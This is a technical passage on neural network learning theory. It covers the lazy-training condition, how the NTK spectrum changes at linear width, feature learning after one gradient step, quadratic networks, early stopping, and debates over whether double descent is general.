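Let h be the vector of the model's outputs at the n training inputs, with first derivatives Dh and second derivatives D²h with respect to the weights. To fit the labels y, the weights have to move a distance of about ‖y − h‖/‖Dh‖. Over that distance, Dh changes by about the distance times ‖D²h‖. This change is small compared with Dh itself if

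‖y − h‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖² ≪ 1

where we evaluate everything at the starting weights. The condition is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

Width does not appear in the ratio. If the model's initial output is zero, multiplying the output by a constant α divides the ratio by α, so even a small model trains lazily when α is large enough. Very wide networks train lazily because the usual scaling of their weights has the same effect.

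For the two-layer network of the earlier sections, with a smooth activation and n proportional to d, we can estimate each factor. The distance ‖y − h‖ is of order √n. The square of ‖Dh‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix, which is of order 1. Each hidden unit contributes to the output with a factor 1/√N, and the second derivatives never mix weights from different units, so ‖D²h‖ is of order 1/√N. The ratio is therefore of order

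√(n/N)

It vanishes if N grows faster than n but stays of order 1 if N is proportional to n, so linear width is the boundary of the lazy regime. For a fixed learning task, Chizat and colleagues' bound also falls as 1/√N under this scaling.

This explains why gradient descent and kernel regression gave different errors at smaller widths in Adlam and Pennington's simulation with 6,000 samples. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 27 at the first error peak, with eight hidden units, and 1 at N = n. It would take 600,000 hidden units to reduce the ratio to 0.1.

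The weights as a whole hardly move, even at linear width. The squared distance from the starting weights to the linearised fit is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is close to n(τ₂ + σ²τ₁) in the notation of the NTK formulas. In the ReLU example with n = 3d, N = 2n, v = 1 and an SNR of 5, this is almost exactly n. If d = 1,000, the total movement is only about 2% of the length of the starting weight vector. But the squared distance averages 0.5 per hidden unit, and each unit has a single output weight with starting variance 1, so the output weights can change by an amount comparable to their starting size.

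Lazily trained networks are easier to analyse, but they tend to predict less accurately. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional inputs with labels from a teacher with three hidden units. As they increased the size of the starting weights, the test error rose until it matched that of the linearised model. They also found that standard convolutional networks lost accuracy when trained lazily, doing no better than some classical linear methods.

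### What changes at linear width

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, studied how much the kernel changes when n, d and N are proportional. They considered gradient descent on the first layer, with the output weights fixed and a smooth activation. They proved that if N is at least a certain multiple of d, training reaches zero error and the sum of the squared changes in the entries of the NTK matrix stays below a constant that does not depend on n.

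This bound implies that the limiting eigenvalue distribution is unchanged, because only a bounded number of the n eigenvalues can move by more than any fixed amount. It still allows a few eigenvalues to move far from the rest. These can strongly affect the test error, since a linear target depends on only one direction of the input.

In their main experiment, they trained the same tanh network in several ways, with n = 2,000, N = 1,500 and d = 1,000. The labels depended mainly on a nonlinear function of one direction β. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of samples, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight.

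| Method | Learning rate | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Almost unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Almost unchanged |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | One outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many large eigenvalues |
| Kernel regression with the starting NTK | – | 0.319 | – |

With a large learning rate or with Adam, the network performed much better than its starting kernel. Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate of SGD step by step and found that the outlier appeared only above a threshold. Above that threshold, the corresponding direction of the weights lined up with β.

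They count the two runs with unchanged eigenvalues as lazy. But these runs have test errors about 15% higher than kernel regression, so an unchanged spectrum is not enough to conclude that the fixed-kernel formula gives the right error. They say that deciding whether a network at this width is still in the kernel regime requires a deeper analysis.

A small convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR images showed a similar pattern. Its NTK spectrum stayed the same under gradient descent, which reached 79% test accuracy. The spectrum changed under SGD, which reached 84%, and changed more under Adam, which reached 86.4%. But a changed spectrum does not guarantee a good fit. In another experiment, the trained weights had many large singular values, yet the network predicted worse than a constant would have. Directions with large singular values help only if they align with the directions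 that determine the labels.

### One gradient step

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) found where the outlier comes from by analysing one step of gradient descent on the first layer. Their network has smaller output weights than under the NTK scaling, so its output starts near zero and its hidden weights have to move further to fit the labels.

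The gradient for hidden unit i is aᵢ times an average of yⱼσ′(zᵢⱼ)xⱼ over the samples j, where zᵢⱼ is the unit's input on sample j. Replacing the slope σ′ by its mean √ζ, as in the reduction of the first-layer kernel, gives a step of about

η√ζ aᵢ Xᵀy/n

In this subsection, η is the learning rate. The gradient step moves every hidden unit's weights along the same vector Xᵀy/n, a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target, so it adds a rank-one matrix to the random weights.

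Whether this addition stands out depends on its size. If the target is linear with r² = 1 and has no noise, their theorem gives an outlying singular value when

ζη²(1 + d/n) > √(N/d)

For a tanh network with n = 3d and N = 6d, this means a learning rate above 2.24. At a rate of 4, the squared cosine of the angle between the outlying direction and β is 0.60.

Ba and colleagues then fit the output weights by ridge regression on a fresh set of samples. If the learning rate stays fixed as N grows, Gaussian equivalence still holds for odd activations. The gradient step always lowers the error of random features regression if the target and the activation both have a linear part, but the model still can't learn the nonlinear part of the target. The improvement vanishes when N is much larger than d.

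With a learning rate of order √N, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length, and Gaussian equivalence fails. Some of the many hidden units have an output weight that gives them a step of the right length. Averaging these units produces a nonlinear function of ⟨β, x⟩. If both the activation and the target are the error function erf, a suitable step length reproduces the target exactly, and the error of the ridge fit is at most of order d/n once n/d is large enough. Random features, the NTK and all smooth kernels that depend only on inner products or distances between inputs have an error of at least 0.040 on this target, which is 9% of the target's variance.

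One training step can beat a fixed kernel, but the proof covers only well-matched pairs of activation and target. It also relies on the fresh samples, because if the same data trained both layers, the features would depend on the label noise, and existing tools couldn't handle the calculation.

### Width and data in trained quadratic networks

We can analyze training to its end in networks with a quadratic activation. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network that trains all its first-layer weights W, with a penalty on their squared size. Because the output weights are all equal and fixed, the network's output depends on W only through the d × d matrix S = WᵀW/√(Nd), and the width N limits the rank of S. The exact results for this model mentioned with the NTK's first peak cover N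 ≥ d, while this paper also covers narrower networks.

The target has the same form as the network, with a matrix whose jth eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−γ) for some γ > 1/2. According to their formula, the trained S looks like the target matrix plus random noise, after shrinking its eigenvalues and keeping at most the N largest positive ones. With a weak penalty, noisy labels and n between d and d², the excess error goes through four ranges as the width grows. Up to constants, it is

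- N^(−(2γ−1)) at small widths, where the network misses the weaker directions of the target,
- Nd/n as the network starts to fit noise,
- n/(Nd) once it can fit all the labels,
- constant at larger widths.

The network has P = Nd trained weights, so the error peaks where P is about n. The NTK's linear transition occurs at the same place, even though the features are now learned. There is no second peak because, in the NTK, that peak came from the output weights, which don't train here.

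With γ = 1, d = 10,000 and a million samples, the error, ignoring constants, falls to about 0.1 at ten hidden units, rises to about 1 at 100, and levels off near 0.16 from about 630 onwards. The ten-unit network has lower error than the very wide one because its limited rank keeps it from fitting noise. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak and, if the network is wide enough, gives the best possible rate.

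Girardin and colleagues derived these results with methods from statistical physics that don't amount to a proof, especially when N is below d and the training problem can have spurious minima. Their simulations with d = 400 agree closely with the formula, even for a single hidden unit. The result supports the idea that the interpolation peak survives feature learning, but this is a favourable case because the inputs are Gaussian and the network can represent the target exactly.

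### Training time and early stopping

The formulas so far assume that training runs to the end, but for a fixed kernel we can also compute the error at any earlier time. By time t, gradient descent with small steps has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue s. Ridge regression with penalty λ fits a fraction s/(s + λ). When λ = 1/t, gradient descent fits more of every component than ridge regression does, but never more than 30% more, so stopping at time t is a lot like using a ridge penalty of 1/t.

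In isotropic linear regression at φ = 1, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, early stopping does almost as well as the best ridge penalty. The error of the minimum-norm fit diverges there, while the best ridge penalty gives an excess error of 1.79. If b starts at zero and changes at the rate Xᵀ(y − Xb)/n, stopping near t = 3 gives an excess error of 1.84.

In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris derived the whole error curve over training time for random features. The peak at N = n comes from eigenvalues close to zero, and fitting the labels along the corresponding eigenvectors takes a very long time. In an example with n = 3d, the error near N = n reaches a minimum between t = 1 and t = 10 and only later rises to the peak. When the sample size varies instead, the peak at n = d appears earlier in training than the one at n = N, because the eigenvalues at n = d stay further from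 zero.

The test error can also rise and fall during a single training run. With N = 2n, noisy labels, large initial output weights and a small penalty, it falls, rises into a long bump and falls again. The final descent takes far longer than the first. In much wider networks, the test error can drop a second time long after the training error has levelled off. The derivation assumes without proof that the random quantities settle at their averages, but Bodin and Macris's simulations match it. They note that the features stay fixed throughout, so extending the method to networks that learn every layer is still a challenge.

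### Is double descent a general law?

Interest in these curves grew with *Deep Double Descent* (2019), in which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. As Bodin and Macris summarise it, test error could rise and then fall again as the model, the data set or the training time grew. Because this happened across a range of architectures and optimisers, double descent looked like a general property of large models.

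The theory predicts a peak in test error only when a model crosses the point where it can fit all its labels, and does so with little regularisation. A tuned penalty, early stopping or averaging over many networks can each remove the peak in the models above. Without such measures, the peak still appears in convolutional networks, as in Cheng and Spiegel's 2026 experiments. Those experiments used completely random labels, so they provide little evidence about the size of the peak on clean data. Large language models are often not overparameterised, so many never reach the point where they can fit all their labels.

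*A U-turn on Double Descent* argues that the published double descent curves for simpler methods plot two kinds of complexity on one horizontal axis. For decision trees, the axis first measures the number of leaves in a single tree and then, once that tree fits the data, the number of trees being averaged. Sharing an axis makes two ordinary curves look like a single double descent curve.

Random features regression partly supports this. Up to N = n, extra width increases the number of directions the model learns. Beyond that, the number stays at n, and extra width only averages out the randomness of the hidden weights. But width controls both effects, so widening an unpenalised network and changing nothing else still produces the peak in test error, however we define complexity.

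Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that double descent happens but denies that it needs a new theory. He traces it back to work by Opper and others in 1989 and points out that linear models show it too. In his view, a flexible model can predict well if it prefers simple functions among those that fit the data, and older theory already makes this precise. One such result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

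test error ≤ training error + √((log 1/π(h) + log 1/δ)/(2n))

for an error rate between 0 and 1. Here π(h) is a weight that we give to the function h before seeing the data, with more weight for functions that have a short description. The bound depends on the function that training finds, and not on how many other functions the model could represent. It can therefore be small for a network trained on real labels and large for the same network trained on random ones.

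With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only if the description is no longer than about 1,400 bits. Yet Wilson cites a refined bound of this type that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. He also reports that larger networks can compress to smaller files than smaller networks can.

This explains how a huge model can generalise at all better than it explains why the error peaks. An upper bound can't show that the error rises, and one has to train the network before evaluating the bound. The random matrix formulas predict the position and shape of the peak in advance, although only for much simpler models.

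Wilson uses effective dimensionality to give intuition for the second descent. This quantity is Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + α), where the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and α is a fixed positive number. In a residual network on CIFAR-100, it rose until the threshold as the layers widened, then fell along with the test loss. But in the simplest example, isotropic linear regression, it rises while the test error falls from its peak. With 100 samples and α = 1, it goes from about 90 at d = 100 to about 99 at d = 200. Effective dimensionality therefore can't be the general reason for the second descent. Wilson does say that it is not a bound in itself and that flatness depends on the model's parameterisation.
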